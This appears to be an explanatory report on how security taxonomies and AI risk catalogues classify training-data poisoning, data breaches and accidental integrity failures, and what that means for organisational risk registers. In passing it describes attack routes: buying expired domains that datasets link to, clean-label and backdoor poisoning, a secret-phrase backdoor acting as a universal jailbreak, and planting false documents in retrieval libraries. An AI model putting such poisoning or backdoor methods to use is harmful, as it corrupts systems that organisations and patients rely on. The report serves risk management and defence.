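# Data poisoning, data breaches and integrity failures in machine-learning pipelines, and how risk registers classify them

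## What are a machine-learning pipeline and a risk register?

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program derives its behaviour from examples, called training data. The resulting program is called a model. A spam filter learns from messages that people have marked as spam. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns from text drawn from much of the public web. Because a model's behaviour depends on its training data, faults in the data can make the model behave wrongly, and confidential information in the data can appear in its output. Attackers can exploit this by planting or altering training data (data poisoning) or by gaining unauthorised access to data (a data breach). Data problems can also be accidental.

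Organisations track such dangers in a risk register, a running record that gives each risk a likelihood, an impact and a person responsible for it. To record a poisoned dataset, an organisation has to classify the risk and estimate its likelihood, in numbers or at least in words. Both steps depend on knowing where the data comes from and who can access it along the way.

### The pipeline, stage by stage

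A machine-learning pipeline is the series of steps from collecting and labelling data, through training and fine-tuning, to deployment and retraining. At every stage, some people can write to the data (add to or change it) and some can read it, and they are often different people. The closest thing to an official account of who has this access is guidance that the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) issued jointly with the US National Security Agency, the FBI and other American, British and New Zealand agencies. The guidance is organised by security task, so for several stages readers have to infer who has access from the work done there.

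At the collection stage, an organisation may take data from its own records, a supplier or the web. Anyone who can publish a web page can add data to a future training set. According to the Australian guidance, many large image datasets are lists of links, some of which lead to expired domains. Anyone who buys one of these domains controls what its links return. Unlike public data, customer or patient records should be accessible only to the staff and systems that handle them.

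During **labelling**, people attach to each item the answer that the model should learn, such as "spam" or "tumour". Labellers have to read the items, and firms often contract this work out, so people outside the organisation may see sensitive records.

**Storage** is the part of the pipeline most like ordinary corporate computing. Engineers, administrators and automated jobs can write to the store, and mostly the same accounts can read it, so one stolen account may let an intruder both read and change the data. The guidance recommends a cryptographically signed ledger that accepts new entries but no changes to old ones, so that nobody can alter the data without leaving a trace.

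**Pretraining** is the first and largest training run, which gives a model its general abilities. The engineers who select, filter and mix the data sources have write access, and the training job reads everything. Pretraining produces a file of numbers, the model's weights. Few organisations pretrain a large model themselves. Most use one from another company, so their model carries the effects of whatever was in that company's data. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that inaccurate material can compromise the first model and then any model built on it.

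**Fine-tuning.** Developers train the model further on a smaller dataset to adapt it to a task. The data may come from in-house staff, contractors who write sample answers, or customers who upload their own files to a vendor's service. R Street Institute's *Harnessing AI's Potential*, a think-tank commentary, notes that attackers can poison either pretraining or fine-tuning. It judges pretraining harder to repair because developers have few alternative datasets, but provides no measurements to support this.

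**Deployment.** The model now answers users' queries. Users cannot read the training data directly, but techniques such as model inversion (working back from a model's outputs to its training data) can recover some of the sensitive content. Anyone who can query the model therefore has weak, unreliable read access to the training data. The operator can read whatever users type in.

**Retraining on feedback.** Operators collect ratings, corrections and conversations and use them in the next round of training, so any user could add to the training data. For this reason, the Australian guidance calls for handling user feedback to the same security standard as the original training data, and for testing the model again each time any feedback goes into it.

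So outsiders can most easily add data at the two ends of the pipeline, collection and feedback, where they don't need to break in. Private data is mostly held in the middle, behind logins. This division is rough, since labelling contractors and model inversion both straddle it, but it partly explains why defences against theft do little to stop poisoned data that enters without a break-in.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

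Information security classifies harm by whether data loses its confidentiality, integrity or availability. Data has confidentiality when only the people entitled to see it can see it. It has integrity when it is accurate, complete and authentic, meaning that its recorded origin is the true one. It has availability when the people who need it can access it. *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management* (2025), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), ties cybersecurity risk to the loss of one or more of these properties.

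Hospital records illustrate the distinction. A companion guide, *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for Enterprise Risk Management* (Quinn, Ivy and colleagues, 2025), lists things that could go wrong with a hospital's data. An outsider might break in and disclose pharmacy records, a malicious or tricked insider might alter them, or a software upgrade might accidentally corrupt the patient database. Suppose the hospital also trains a model on this data to flag dangerous prescriptions.

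- The disclosure is a **data breach**: unauthorised access to, or disclosure of, data in the pipeline (some laws define the term more widely). Confidentiality is gone, yet the model flags prescriptions exactly as well as before.
- The alteration is **data poisoning** if the insider makes it in order to change what the model learns, say so that it stops flagging one particular drug. An insider who falsifies records merely to hide a theft of pills damages the training data too, but that is fraud with a side effect.
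- The botched upgrade is an accidental **integrity failure**. If it shifts a decimal point in the dose column, the model learns the wrong doses and nobody has attacked anything.

An integrity failure is any loss of accuracy, completeness or authenticity in data or a model, whether by attack or by accident. Data poisoning is an integrity failure caused by deliberate tampering with training data. Tampering can also affect availability, though less directly. For example, a hospital that discovers it may have to switch the model off while staff work out which records to trust.

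A single incident can fall into more than one of these categories. ISO's international standard *Risk management* (2018) states in a note to its definitions that an event can itself be a source of risk. For example, someone who steals an administrator's password can use it to copy the records, which is a breach, and then to edit a few hundred of them, which may be poisoning.

The damage also doesn't reliably reveal the intent. The Australian Cyber Security Centre offers a rule of thumb for telling poisoning from drift, the natural divergence of live data from the data a model learned on. Slow change suggests drift, and abrupt change suggests an attacker. But the first cause of drift the Centre lists is an upstream system switching a field from miles to kilometres, which would presumably cause an abrupt change. The rule may still be right more often than not, but it is a weak basis for recording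 an incident as malicious in a risk register.

### What a register entry contains

ISO defines a risk register as a "record of information about identified risks", a definition that NIST quotes. NIST's template has twelve fields.

| Field | What the organisation writes there |
|---|---|
| Identifier, priority | A reference number, and a rank against the other entries |
| Description | A short scenario covering the threat, the asset, the method and the harm |
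| Category | The heading that groups this entry with similar ones |
| Likelihood | How probable the scenario is before any further response |
| Impact | What the scenario would cost if it came about |
| Exposure | Likelihood and impact combined |
| Response type, cost and description | What the organisation will do about the risk, and at what price |
| Owner | The person or office accountable for it |
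| Status | Where matters stand now |

Each description in a risk register should trace the risk from cause to effect. In an example entry for a breach from Quinn and colleagues, an outside criminal exploits a software flaw in a customer-data website and takes confidential data, with consequences for revenue, reputation and regulation. "Data poisoning" alone would not meet their standard, because it leaves out who does it, through which stage of the pipeline, and what the model then gets wrong.

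Analysts calculate exposure by multiplying the chance of a successful attack by its cost. In another example from Quinn and colleagues, a health system holds about 12,000 records. Its analysts put the chance that a known criminal group will target it at 70%, and the chance that such an attack would succeed at 30%, which makes 21% overall. A successful attack would cost about $1.3 million if the attackers destroy the data and $2.5 million if they disclose it. The exposure is therefore between $273,000 (0.21 × $1.3 million) and $525,000 (0.21 × $2.5 million). This estimate is only as reliable as the two percentages. The analysts based the 70% on the group's past targets and the 30% on internal testing and network scans. Quinn and colleagues write that without supporting data such methods "amount to little more than a guess", so an organisation that wants to do the same for poisoning needs comparable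 evidence for both percentages.

Under ISO's definition, likelihood may be objective or subjective, and an organisation may express it in general terms or as a probability. ISO (2018) also advises organisations to consider how confident they are in their analysis, and notes that highly uncertain events are hard to quantify, which is a problem when the consequences are severe. "Medium" is therefore a legitimate entry, but it conveys very little unless the reasons for it are recorded. NIST provides a longer risk detail record for this purpose, linked to the register, with room for assumptions, evidence, names and dates.

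An entry also needs to specify whether it describes inherent, current or residual risk. Inherent risk is what would exist if the organisation had done nothing. Current risk takes account of the measures already in place, and residual risk is what remains after the planned response. Under ISO's guidelines, organisations should document and monitor residual risk, as well as any risk for which no treatment works well enough.

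None of this is specific to AI. ISO's general risk management standard requires documentation but doesn't prescribe a register. Its AI counterpart, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management* (2023), follows it clause by clause and adds guidance on AI where its drafters saw a need. They added none for the first three principles of risk management. The additions include annexes on AI-related objectives and sources of risk. *ISO/IEC 23894:2023*, a summary by the American standards body ANSI, lists the quality of training data, privacy, robustness and security as separate objectives. A poisoned dataset plausibly affects three of these four.

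### Registers, catalogues and taxonomies

People use "register" loosely for documents with different purposes. In the strict sense, a **risk register** is an organisation's record of its own exposure to risk. A **risk catalogue** is a published list of things that can go wrong with AI in general, such as the repository that researchers at MIT maintain. It usually gives no likelihoods because they depend on the organisation. For example, the chance that somebody poisons a hospital's prescription model depends on the hospital. An **attack taxonomy** is a published classification of deliberate attacks, such as the one NIST keeps for machine learning.

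Risk managers can use catalogues and taxonomies as sources for a register. Quinn and colleagues treat MITRE ATT&CK, a knowledge base of methods that real intruders use, as a way to help risk managers think of threats and weaknesses before they write their own scenarios. A list of catalogue entries becomes a register only when somebody adds the organisation's own estimates of likelihood and impact and an owner for each risk.

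The risks a register covers depend on the sources used to build it. An attack taxonomy omits accidents by design, so an organisation that builds its register from one alone will list malicious insiders but not botched upgrades.

### Why the category matters

Quinn and colleagues allow almost any scheme for a risk register's category field, as long as it helps an enterprise combine its registers. They suggest grouping risks by family of security controls, by type of threat or by the part of the business affected. Their examples of threat types are intentional disclosures, unintended modifications, system failures and natural disasters. The list is only illustrative, but it omits deliberate modification, the type that would include poisoning.

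Other guidance classifies these risks differently. R Street puts poisoning under data integrity and breaches under infrastructure. The Australian guidance uses the data supply chain, maliciously modified data and drift as its main headings. It covers poisoning under the first two and mentions breaches mainly as something to protect against and monitor for. Organisations that follow different schemes could therefore file the same incident under different headings.

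The category an organization gives the incident affects, among other things, who owns it. NIST's template keeps category and owner in separate fields, but an entry under "privacy" will tend to go to the privacy office, one under "supply chain" to procurement, and one under "data quality" to the team that built the model. Only some of these groups can do anything about a tampered web page.

The category also affects which controls are chosen, most directly when the categories are themselves families of controls, as in NIST's illustration. A team that files a poisoning entry under "access control" is likely to consider stronger logins and tighter permissions. Those might stop the hospital's insider, but not a stranger who edits a public page before the collector visits it. If the team files the same entry under "supply chain", it is likely to ask about provenance, the recorded origin and history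 of the data.

Classification also affects how risks are totalled. System-level registers feed into organisational ones, which feed into an enterprise-wide register that senior executives use to allocate money. NIST (2025) devotes a separate report to this process. If three subsidiaries each have a $400,000 exposure to tampered training data, but one files it under supply chain, another under access control and the third under data quality, the board sees three medium-sized risks instead of a combined exposure of $1.2 million.

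## How do security taxonomies classify attacks on training data?

An organisation that needs a category for a poisoned dataset can take one from an attack taxonomy. The main taxonomies differ in whether they sort attacks by the attacker's goal, the technique used, the weakness exploited or the stage of the pipeline attacked. The same attack therefore gets a different label in each, and can have several at once in NIST's taxonomy.

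### NIST's five dimensions

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is NIST's taxonomy of attacks that exploit the way AI systems learn from data. It classifies each attack by the type of system, the stage of the system's life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

NIST has separate taxonomies for predictive and generative AI because, although many attacks work on both, generative systems face some additional ones. Predictive AI assigns a label or a number to an input, as the hospital's prescription model does, while generative AI produces text, images or other content.

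A model's life cycle has two main stages, training and deployment. Poisoning happens during training. During deployment, an attacker can alter an input so that the model produces a wrong output (evasion), or work out private information from the model's outputs.

Attackers can have three goals against either type of system. An availability breakdown stops people from using the system promptly and reliably. An integrity violation makes the model perform wrongly in the way the attacker wants. A privacy compromise leaks restricted information about the training data or the model. For generative AI, NIST adds misuse, where the attacker gets around the owner's restrictions on the system's output.

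NIST uses "availability" and "integrity" to classify what happens to the model, which differs from their ordinary use. In general information security, anyone who tampers with a patient's record damages the integrity of the data, whatever their aim. Under NIST's categories, if poisoned records make the prescription model so erratic that doctors can't use it, that is an availability breakdown, even though the software is still running. If the model only stops flagging one drug, that is an integrity violation. A register entry that lists only "integrity" is therefore ambiguous, because it could refer to the data or the model.

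Capabilities describe what the attacker controls. For predictive AI, Vassilev and colleagues list control of training data, the model, inputs at deployment and source code, plus the ability to send queries. They also include a restriction called the label limit, under which the attacker can change the training examples but not their labels. Attacks under this restriction are called clean-label attacks. A backdoor usually requires control of both the training data and the later inputs, because the attacker has to plant a trigger during training and present it at deployment.

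Attacker capability is probably the most useful dimension for a risk register, since an organisation can compare the capabilities an attack needs with its list of who can write to what.

The attacker's knowledge ranges from everything about the system, in white-box attacks, to little or nothing, in black-box attacks. Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical and explain that researchers study white-box attacks mainly to test systems against the worst case. A successful white-box experiment is therefore weaker evidence for a risk register's likelihood field than a successful black-box one.

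In these terms, the hospital insider who edits records to hide one drug is attacking a predictive system during training. The insider's goal is an integrity violation, their capability is control of some training data, and they may know very little about the model. NIST calls this targeted poisoning.

None of this shows how likely an attack on the hospital's training data is. Vassilev and colleagues also don't recommend how much risk to tolerate, because that depends on the organisation and the use.

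### One attack, several index entries

The 2025 edition introduced a numbered index so that other documents could refer to individual attacks. Each identifier begins with NISTAML. The table shows where the index places attacks that involve poisoned data or models.

| Attack | Identifier | Under predictive AI | Under generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | .013 | Availability | Availability, integrity |
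| Clean-label poisoning | .012 | Availability, integrity | Not listed |
| Clean-label backdoor | .021 | Integrity | Not listed |
| Backdoor poisoning | .023 | Integrity | Integrity, privacy |
| Targeted poisoning | .024 | Integrity | Integrity |
| Model poisoning | .011 | Availability | Not listed |
| Model poisoning | .026 | Integrity | Not listed |
| Model poisoning | .051 | Supply chain | Supply chain |
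| Training data attacks | .037 | Not listed | Privacy |

Some of this overlap is reasonable, because poisoned data can make a chatbot useless (an availability failure) or make it repeat a particular falsehood (an integrity failure). But the code for data poisoning, .013, looks like a subdivision of availability (.01) even when it is listed under integrity (.02). An organisation that sorts its register by identifier would therefore file every case under availability, including a chatbot that works normally except for repeating one planted falsehood. Model poisoning has the opposite problem, because it has a separate code under each heading.

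HITRUST, an American body that certifies organisations' security, uses NIST's definition in its *data poisoning* entry but lists integrity as the only impact, so a company that follows both schemes would have to reconcile them.

It is less obvious why backdoor poisoning also comes under privacy. Vassilev and colleagues give no example of a backdoor that leaks data in their section on poisoning generative models. They do cite work on predictive models in which poisoning helped an attacker infer a global property of the training data, such as the share of records with a sensitive attribute. Yet the index has no poisoning entry under privacy for predictive AI.

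The index has a similar gap under misuse. Vassilev and colleagues describe a backdoor in which a secret phrase works as a universal jailbreak, removing the model's restrictions on any request. This backdoor closely fits their definition of misuse, but the only attack the index lists under misuse is prompt injection, in which the attacker puts instructions into the model's input.

For anyone building a register, the biggest mismatch between the report's body and its index concerns the supply chain. The body classifies data poisoning of generative models as one of two supply-chain attacks, alongside model poisoning, and gives the example of buying expired domains that a published dataset still links to. The index lists only model poisoning under "supply chain", so a procurement officer who looks there would find malicious models from suppliers but not malicious data.

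Hyrum Anderson and Alie Fordyce, who co-wrote the report, partly explain the confusion in a blog post for their employer, Cisco. They write that NIST's diagram of attacks on generative AI omits supply-chain attacks because these are not a violation specific to a model. Availability, integrity, privacy and misuse describe an attacker's goal, whereas "supply chain" describes the attacker's route in. An attack can have both, so data poisoning can reasonably appear under both integrity and supply chain, and the index would be clearer if it listed it that way.

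Identifier .037 looks more like a mistake. The index calls it "training data attacks" and lists it under privacy, which suggests data theft, but in the body it marks a paragraph on training-time attacks that discusses data poisoning and model poisoning. On 3 June 2025, NIST posted a notice on the web page for the report by Vassilev and colleagues about an error on page x, the first page of the index. That error might account for an oddity in the predictive half, but the generative entries for supply chain and .037 are on the following page.

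NIST (2025) plans to update the report every year, so the identifiers may change. A register that uses one should also record the edition.

### Techniques, weaknesses and life-cycle stages

MITRE ATLAS is the AI counterpart of ATT&CK, the knowledge base of intruders' methods. It groups attack techniques under tactics, the immediate aims of an operation, such as keeping a foothold in a system. Its main entry for data poisoning, *Poison Training Data* (AML.T0020), covers changes to a dataset or its labels that embed a vulnerability in the models trained on it. The poisoned data can come through a supplier, or an intruder can alter the data after breaking in. An input containing a trigger later activates the vulnerability. This description fits backdoors well but fits availability poisoning badly, because availability poisoning makes a model worse overall and doesn't need a trigger.

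Three other ATLAS entries cover parts of the same attack:

- MITRE's *Publish Poisoned Datasets* (AML.T0019) covers an attacker who releases poisoned data publicly, either as a new dataset or as an altered copy of an existing one.
- MITRE's *Data* (AML.T0010.002) is a form of supply-chain compromise. It includes changing the labels that an outside labelling service produces for a private dataset.
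- MITRE's *Poison AI Model* (AML.T0018.000) covers manipulation of a model's weights, including by training the model on poisoned data. Unlike AML.T0020, this entry explicitly allows for a general loss of performance.

Someone who poisons a copy of a popular dataset, publishes it and waits for a company to train on it could use all four techniques. This overlap causes less trouble here than in NIST's index because the techniques are successive steps in one operation, and an incident report can list them in order. The overlap is still awkward for a risk register, where each row normally describes a whole scenario and has one category.

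The tactics fit poisoning only partly. PromptRiskDB, a website that compiles information on AI threats, lists AML.T0020 under two tactics, resource development and persistence. Persistence means keeping access to a system, and MITRE gives poisoned training data as an example of what intruders leave behind for that purpose. This makes sense for an attacker who has broken in, but someone who edits a public web page before a company collects it has no access to keep.

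OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes guidance on software security, organizes its Top 10 for large language model applications by vulnerability. The entry LLM04:2025 combines data poisoning with model poisoning, so a risk manager does not have to decide which of the two has occurred. However, the remedies may differ. A company with a poisoned dataset may have to clean it and retrain, while one that downloaded a poisoned model may be able to switch suppliers.

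OWASP's AI Exchange, an online guide, sorts attacks by life-cycle stage instead. Its *Development-time threats* covers the environment in which engineers prepare data and build models, and that environment's suppliers. It groups data leaks, poisoning, theft of intellectual property and supply-chain attacks together because all of them can happen there. OWASP points out that ordinary software developers can usually test with fake data, while machine-learning engineers need real and often sensitive data. The development environment therefore needs protection that companies traditionally reserve for live systems.

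Sorting by stage groups a breach and a poisoning of the same data store, so the team that runs the store sees both. It also shows trade-offs, such as those in federated learning, where several organisations train a model jointly without pooling their data. OWASP notes that this lowers the risk of all the data leaking but raises the risk that some of it will, and gives poisoners more places to attack. A register with separate owners for privacy and integrity could easily list the benefit in one row and omit the drawback from another.

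The stages can overlap, though. Some models keep training on data from live use, so part of their training data is in the operational environment. OWASP treats this as an exception within its development section.

Cisco's taxonomy sorts primarily by the attacker's objective. Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025) list 19 objectives, 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques in *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*. A fourth level, procedures, covers the exact instructions and tools an attacker uses, which they consider too numerous and changeable to count. Each technique has a code that ties it to one objective. This is a simplification, since Chang and colleagues acknowledge that techniques often serve several objectives, but it makes totals easier because no technique is counted under two objectives.

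Cisco also rates its own framework and others on seven criteria, such as coverage of supply chains and of systems with several AI agents. Its framework gets a "yes" on all seven, while ATLAS, NIST and OWASP each get one "yes" and mostly "partial" or "no" on the rest. These ratings are poor evidence that an organisation should switch to Cisco's framework, because they are Cisco's own and the criteria closely match the features it set out to build.

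*Known Attacks and Their Impacts on AI Systems*, a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, combines several of these approaches. AISI Japan's *Known Attacks and Their Impacts on AI Systems* (2026) sorts 12 types of attack by the part of the system they target: training, the model, its inputs or its outputs. For each type it then lists the possible effects on confidentiality, integrity and availability, and what the attacker must be able to do. Data poisoning appears once, with effects in all three categories:

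- **Confidentiality:** an attacker who can inject training data and send the model a large number of queries may learn about the remaining training data.
- **Integrity:** injected data can make the model malfunction.
- **Availability:** injected data can make unlearning fail. Unlearning is the removal of particular training samples from what a model has learned.

This layout suits a register better than NIST's index does, because an organisation can keep one entry for the attack and record its consequences separately. The availability label is debatable, since a patient whose records remain in a model after the hospital promised to remove them would presumably call that a privacy problem.

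Security taxonomies differ on how to classify a false document planted in a chatbot's library. Many chatbots look up documents before answering, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. An attacker who adds a false document to the library can change the chatbot's answers without touching its training data. Vassilev and colleagues discuss this under indirect prompt injection, which covers attacks through outside material that a model reads while in use. AISI Japan has a separate type for it, knowledge poisoning, and treats it as an attack on inputs. OWASP argues that such a library does the same job as training data and needs the same controls. A strict definition of data poisoning would exclude it. OWASP's approach is probably the most helpful for an organisation deciding whom to put in charge of the library, since anyone who can add or change documents can corrupt the answers.

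### What the taxonomies leave out

Vassilev and colleagues exclude design and implementation flaws that cause failures, such as inaccuracy, without an adversary. They also leave attacks on the platforms that host AI systems to traditional cybersecurity taxonomies. AISI Japan's guide covers only attacks that interfere with a model's training or operation, or that exploit or tamper with its inputs and outputs. It excludes, for example, the theft of a model by someone who breaks in through a flaw in a network device. It includes attacks that recover information from a device's memory while a model is running on it, so physical access alone does not put an attack out of scope.

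These limits are reasonable. In his slide presentation *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy*, Vassilev (2025) separates adversarial risk from inherent risk, which includes errors, implementation flaws and weaknesses in the hosting platform. He notes that other standards address inherent risk. AISI Japan likewise assumes that organisations need conventional security measures anyway. A stolen password works much the same way whether the server holds training data or payroll records, so a taxonomy of AI attacks would gain little by repeating what ATT&CK already covers.

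Accidents also don't fit the structure. Three of NIST's five dimensions describe the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and a botched software upgrade has no attacker. Accidents also don't adapt to defences. Vassilev and colleagues want researchers to try to break their own defences because attackers will find new methods, but a check that catches a misplaced decimal point today will probably still catch it next year. Covering only deliberate attacks also keeps the subject manageable, as a search in July 2024 found more than 11,000 papers on adversarial machine learning since 2021.

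Whoever fills in the risk register will find no NIST identifier for the hospital's botched upgrade, although the upgrade could do more damage than the insider. Vassilev names only one standard on his slide for inherent risk, and it covers secure software development for generative AI. Someone worried about dose data in a predictive model might not think to look there.

These taxonomies may also leave out data theft. If an intruder uses a stolen password to copy the hospital's records and then poison them, AISI Japan's test covers the poisoning, because it interferes with training, but apparently not the copying. NIST's treatment is similar, since its privacy category concentrates on leaks from deployed models. A register based on either document would include patients' details leaking through a model's answers but could miss the theft of the whole database.

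Staff can't reliably infer intent from damage, so they may need weeks to establish whether someone corrupted the dose column on purpose. They can't use an attack taxonomy properly until they know. OWASP's guidance is more practical here because it recommends integrity checks against both unauthorised changes and mistakes. These checks include hashes, which are short digital fingerprints that change if a file changes. A hash comparison fails whether an attacker edited the file or a faulty disk corrupted it, so the hospital can assign the control and its owner before anyone knows the cause.

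Although Vassilev and colleagues draw a boundary around their taxonomy, they cite studies of real vulnerabilities which suggest that organisations should secure data, models, software, networks and storage together. A large company with an established cybersecurity register and a data-quality team may leave few gaps if it uses NIST's taxonomy for the remaining risks, but a small firm that treats the index as a complete checklist is much more exposed.

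## Where do general catalogues of AI risk put poisoning, breaches and integrity failures?

The hospital's botched upgrade has no identifier in NIST's attack taxonomy, and the theft of its database may not have one either. A general catalogue of AI risks should have a place for both, because it covers harm from any cause. The MIT AI Risk Repository, one of the largest, covers all three threats. It has a single heading for poisoning, but breaches and accidents each fit under at least two. Other catalogues divide them differently.

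### How MIT's researchers built the repository

In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) collected 1,725 risks from 74 documents, each of which proposes its own classification of AI risks. They found 17,288 records and screened 7,945 of them by title and abstract, using software that puts likely matches first. They stopped when further screening seemed unlikely to find more. They then read 91 documents in full, kept 43, and later added 31 recommended by experts and the public. About a third of the documents are preprints, and 93% appeared after 2020.

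The researchers kept each document's version of a risk as its authors presented it. PromptRiskDB, which republishes entries from the repository, therefore separately lists "Data poisoning", "Poisoning", "Poisoning Attacks", "Fine-tuning dataset poisoning" and "Vulnerability to Poisoning and Backdoors". So 1,725 is a count of descriptions, and the number of different risks is probably much smaller.

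The researchers also excluded documents about a single category of risk, a single sector or a single location. An attack taxonomy such as NIST's covers only one category, so it would not qualify. The repository's material on poisoning therefore comes from broad frameworks, and a risk manager who needs the difference between targeted and availability poisoning will probably have to consult a specialist source.

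Slattery and colleagues classify the risks in two ways. Their Causal Taxonomy gives each risk three codes:

- **Entity:** a human, an AI system, or "other", which includes interactions between the two and unclear cases.
- **Intent:** intentional if the outcome is an expected result of pursuing a goal, unintentional if it is unexpected, and "other" if the source doesn't specify.
- **Timing:** before deployment, after deployment, or "other", which includes risks that span both.

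Their Domain Taxonomy sorts risks by hazard and harm into seven domains and 24 subdomains. Four of the subdomains matter most here.

| Subdomain | Share of risks | Share of documents |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 Compromise of privacy | 5% | 56% |
| 2.2 Security vulnerabilities and attacks | 7% | 34% |
| 3.1 False or misleading information | 3% | 37% |
| 7.3 Lack of capability or robustness | 8% | 56% |

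Slattery and colleagues built each taxonomy by taking an existing one, trying to classify the risks with it, and revising it until the risks fitted. For the domains, they started from a 2022 taxonomy of language-model risks by Weidinger and colleagues. Its six areas included information hazards and misinformation, but none covered attacks on AI systems or failures of the systems themselves. Slattery and colleagues added both. Subdomains 2.2 and 7.3 are therefore extensions to a scheme designed around the harms of language models, which helps explain why they overlap with the older headings.

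### Poisoning

Subdomain 2.2 covers exploitable weaknesses in AI systems, development tools and hardware. In their longer description, Slattery and colleagues list poisoning as one kind of adversarial attack, alongside inputs that deceive a deployed model and attempts to extract information from one.

PromptRiskDB shows the causal codes human, intentional and pre-deployment for its "Data poisoning" entry and for its entries on poisoned fine-tuning data and on poisoning and backdoors. According to Slattery and colleagues, this combination accounts for about 2% of all coded risks in the repository, or roughly 30 entries, whereas deliberate human action after deployment accounts for 18%.

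However, the codes aren't uniform. PromptRiskDB also reproduces a general entry on "adversarial AI", which mentions poisoning together with evasion and the copying of models. Its codes are "other", "intentional" and "post-deployment". The timing code is defensible because the coder had to choose one timing for a mixed group of attacks, but anyone who filters the database for pre-deployment risks will miss the entry.

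Retraining is also hard to classify by timing. Slattery and colleagues treat a system as deployed once end users, not just developers, are using it. If users then feed it malicious corrections that go into the next training run, the poisoning happens after one deployment and before another. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that continuous retraining blurs their categories. "Other" is probably the right code here, but it also covers risks with no specified timing.

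The intent code is broader than the definition of poisoning. Suppose a labeller marks every prescription "safe" to finish early. The wrong labels are an expected result of pursuing a goal, so on a literal reading they are intentional. But the labeller doesn't care what the model learns, so this isn't poisoning in the strict sense. An organisation that counts intentional, pre-deployment risks as attacks would therefore count some careless work as an attack.

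Poisoning can also come from people most of us wouldn't call criminals. The example in PromptRiskDB's *Poisoning* is Nightshade, a tool artists use to make invisible changes to their images before posting them online, to damage any model that trains on them. To the company training the model this is an attack on its data, but to the artist it is a defence against unauthorised use. The entry is in 2.2 with the other attacks because the repository classifies the danger to the AI system and has no code for whether the attacker has a grievance.

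Searching by name can also mislead. The Nightshade entry comes from a taxonomy of generative-AI misuse that places poisoning under "model integrity". The taxonomy has a separate heading for data integrity, which PromptRiskDB lists as a post-deployment risk in its entry *Misuse tactics to compromise GenAI systems (Data integrity)*. A data-quality manager who looks for poisoned training data under "data integrity" would therefore find a different risk.

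### Breaches

Breaches fall under two subdomains. Subdomain 2.1 covers AI systems that memorise and leak personal data or infer private facts about people, as well as unauthorised sharing of data and the loss of confidential intellectual property. The description of 2.2 includes "data and privacy breaches" among the results of an exploited vulnerability.

Some cases are easy to classify. If the hospital's model reveals a patient's address in an answer, that belongs in 2.1. So does an accidental leak cited by Slattery and colleagues, in which Samsung employees gave confidential material to OpenAI while using ChatGPT for help with code.

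The theft of a training database is harder to place. Someone who copies it from a badly secured server has exploited a vulnerability, which suggests 2.2, but the harm is a loss of privacy, which suggests 2.1. The theft doesn't fit the opening of 2.1 well, because no AI system has leaked or inferred anything. An ordinary server isn't a good match for 2.2 either, since most of the weaknesses the researchers list there are in coding tools, machine-learning libraries, graphics processors and models.

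Slattery and colleagues state that their domains aren't mutually exclusive, but in the database they assign a risk that fits several subdomains to the single most relevant one. The choice will often depend on how the original author described the risk. A document that explains how the thief got in would probably go under 2.2, and one that focuses on what the patients lost would probably go under 2.1. The repository's subdomain totals therefore don't show how many entries concern breaches, and a risk manager looking for those entries should search both subdomains.

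The underlying difficulty is that 2.1 describes a harm and 2.2 describes a way of causing harm. Ideally, a taxonomy of effects would have headings only for harms and leave attacks to the causal codes. But entries on poisoning would then be scattered among misinformation, discrimination and any other harms a poisoned model might produce. The present arrangement is less consistent but more useful to a security team.

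More than half of the documents have an entry under subdomain 2.1, but only about a third have one under 2.2. An organisation that adopts a single general framework instead of the whole repository is therefore more likely to find privacy on its list than attacks on its training data. These figures may understate the coverage of attacks, because a document can mention poisoning inside a broader entry that the coders assigned elsewhere. The median document covers only 8 of the 24 subdomains, and none covers all of them.

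### Accidents

The repository has no subdomain for accidentally corrupted data. It classifies risks by effect, so the right subdomain depends on what a model trained on that data gets wrong.

Slattery and colleagues list noisy training data under 3.1, false or misleading information, as a common source of false statements by language models. They restrict this subdomain to accidents. If a medical chatbot recommends the wrong dose because a table was accidentally corrupted, the case belongs under 3.1, but if somebody poisoned the table, it belongs under 2.2. The patient receives the same advice either way, so intent determines the category here, even though the scheme nominally classifies harms.

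A scrambled dose column makes the hospital's model flag the wrong prescriptions. Since the model doesn't write text, this failure is closer to 7.3, lack of capability or robustness, which covers systems that fail to do their job. Slattery and colleagues give four reasons for such failures: the system lacks a skill, it meets conditions its developers did not anticipate in training, it can't handle disturbed or malicious inputs, or it contains bugs and design errors. None explicitly covers records corrupted before training, though the last comes closest if a faulty import counts as a bug.

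The entry would not stand out there either. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, uses MIT's subdomains and has 253 incidents under 7.3, so that heading gives little indication that the data was at fault.

A third possibility is 1.3, unequal performance across groups. If the import scrambled only one clinic's records, and that clinic mostly treats one ethnic group, the model might work poorly only for that group. The hospital could then file a processing error as discrimination. That would describe the harm correctly, but it might send the entry to people who have no access to the import software.

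The causal codes are more helpful for accidents. A botched import counts as human, unintentional and pre-deployment, a combination that accounts for about 3% of coded risks. That is slightly more than the share for deliberate human action before deployment, though both figures are rounded. The codes also show that subdomain 2.2 covers more than attacks. Of the 50 entries PromptRiskDB displays for it, 38 are coded intentional, 7 unintentional and 5 "other". Some vulnerabilities start as mistakes, and the code can refer to the mistake rather than its later exploitation.

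### What the repository's figures can support

Of all the coded risks, 13% arise before deployment, 62% after it, and 25% in both phases or at an unspecified time. The extra documents have hardly changed the balance since the first version, for which ITPro's *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks* reported 10% for development and 65% for deployment.

The 13% is a share of catalogue entries, so it reflects how much authors wrote about each phase and is not evidence that dangers to training data are comparatively rare. Slattery and colleagues point out that the appropriate share would depend on how frequent and severe the risks are, which they did not study. They worry that too much attention to deployed systems could obscure threats from development.

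The percentages also depend on how finely each author divides a subject. In the visible part of PromptRiskDB's list for 2.2, 28 of the 50 entries come from three documents. If one author describes nine ways of attacking a deployed chatbot and another describes poisoning once, the repository will have nine entries on chatbot attacks and one on poisoning, however often each happens in practice.

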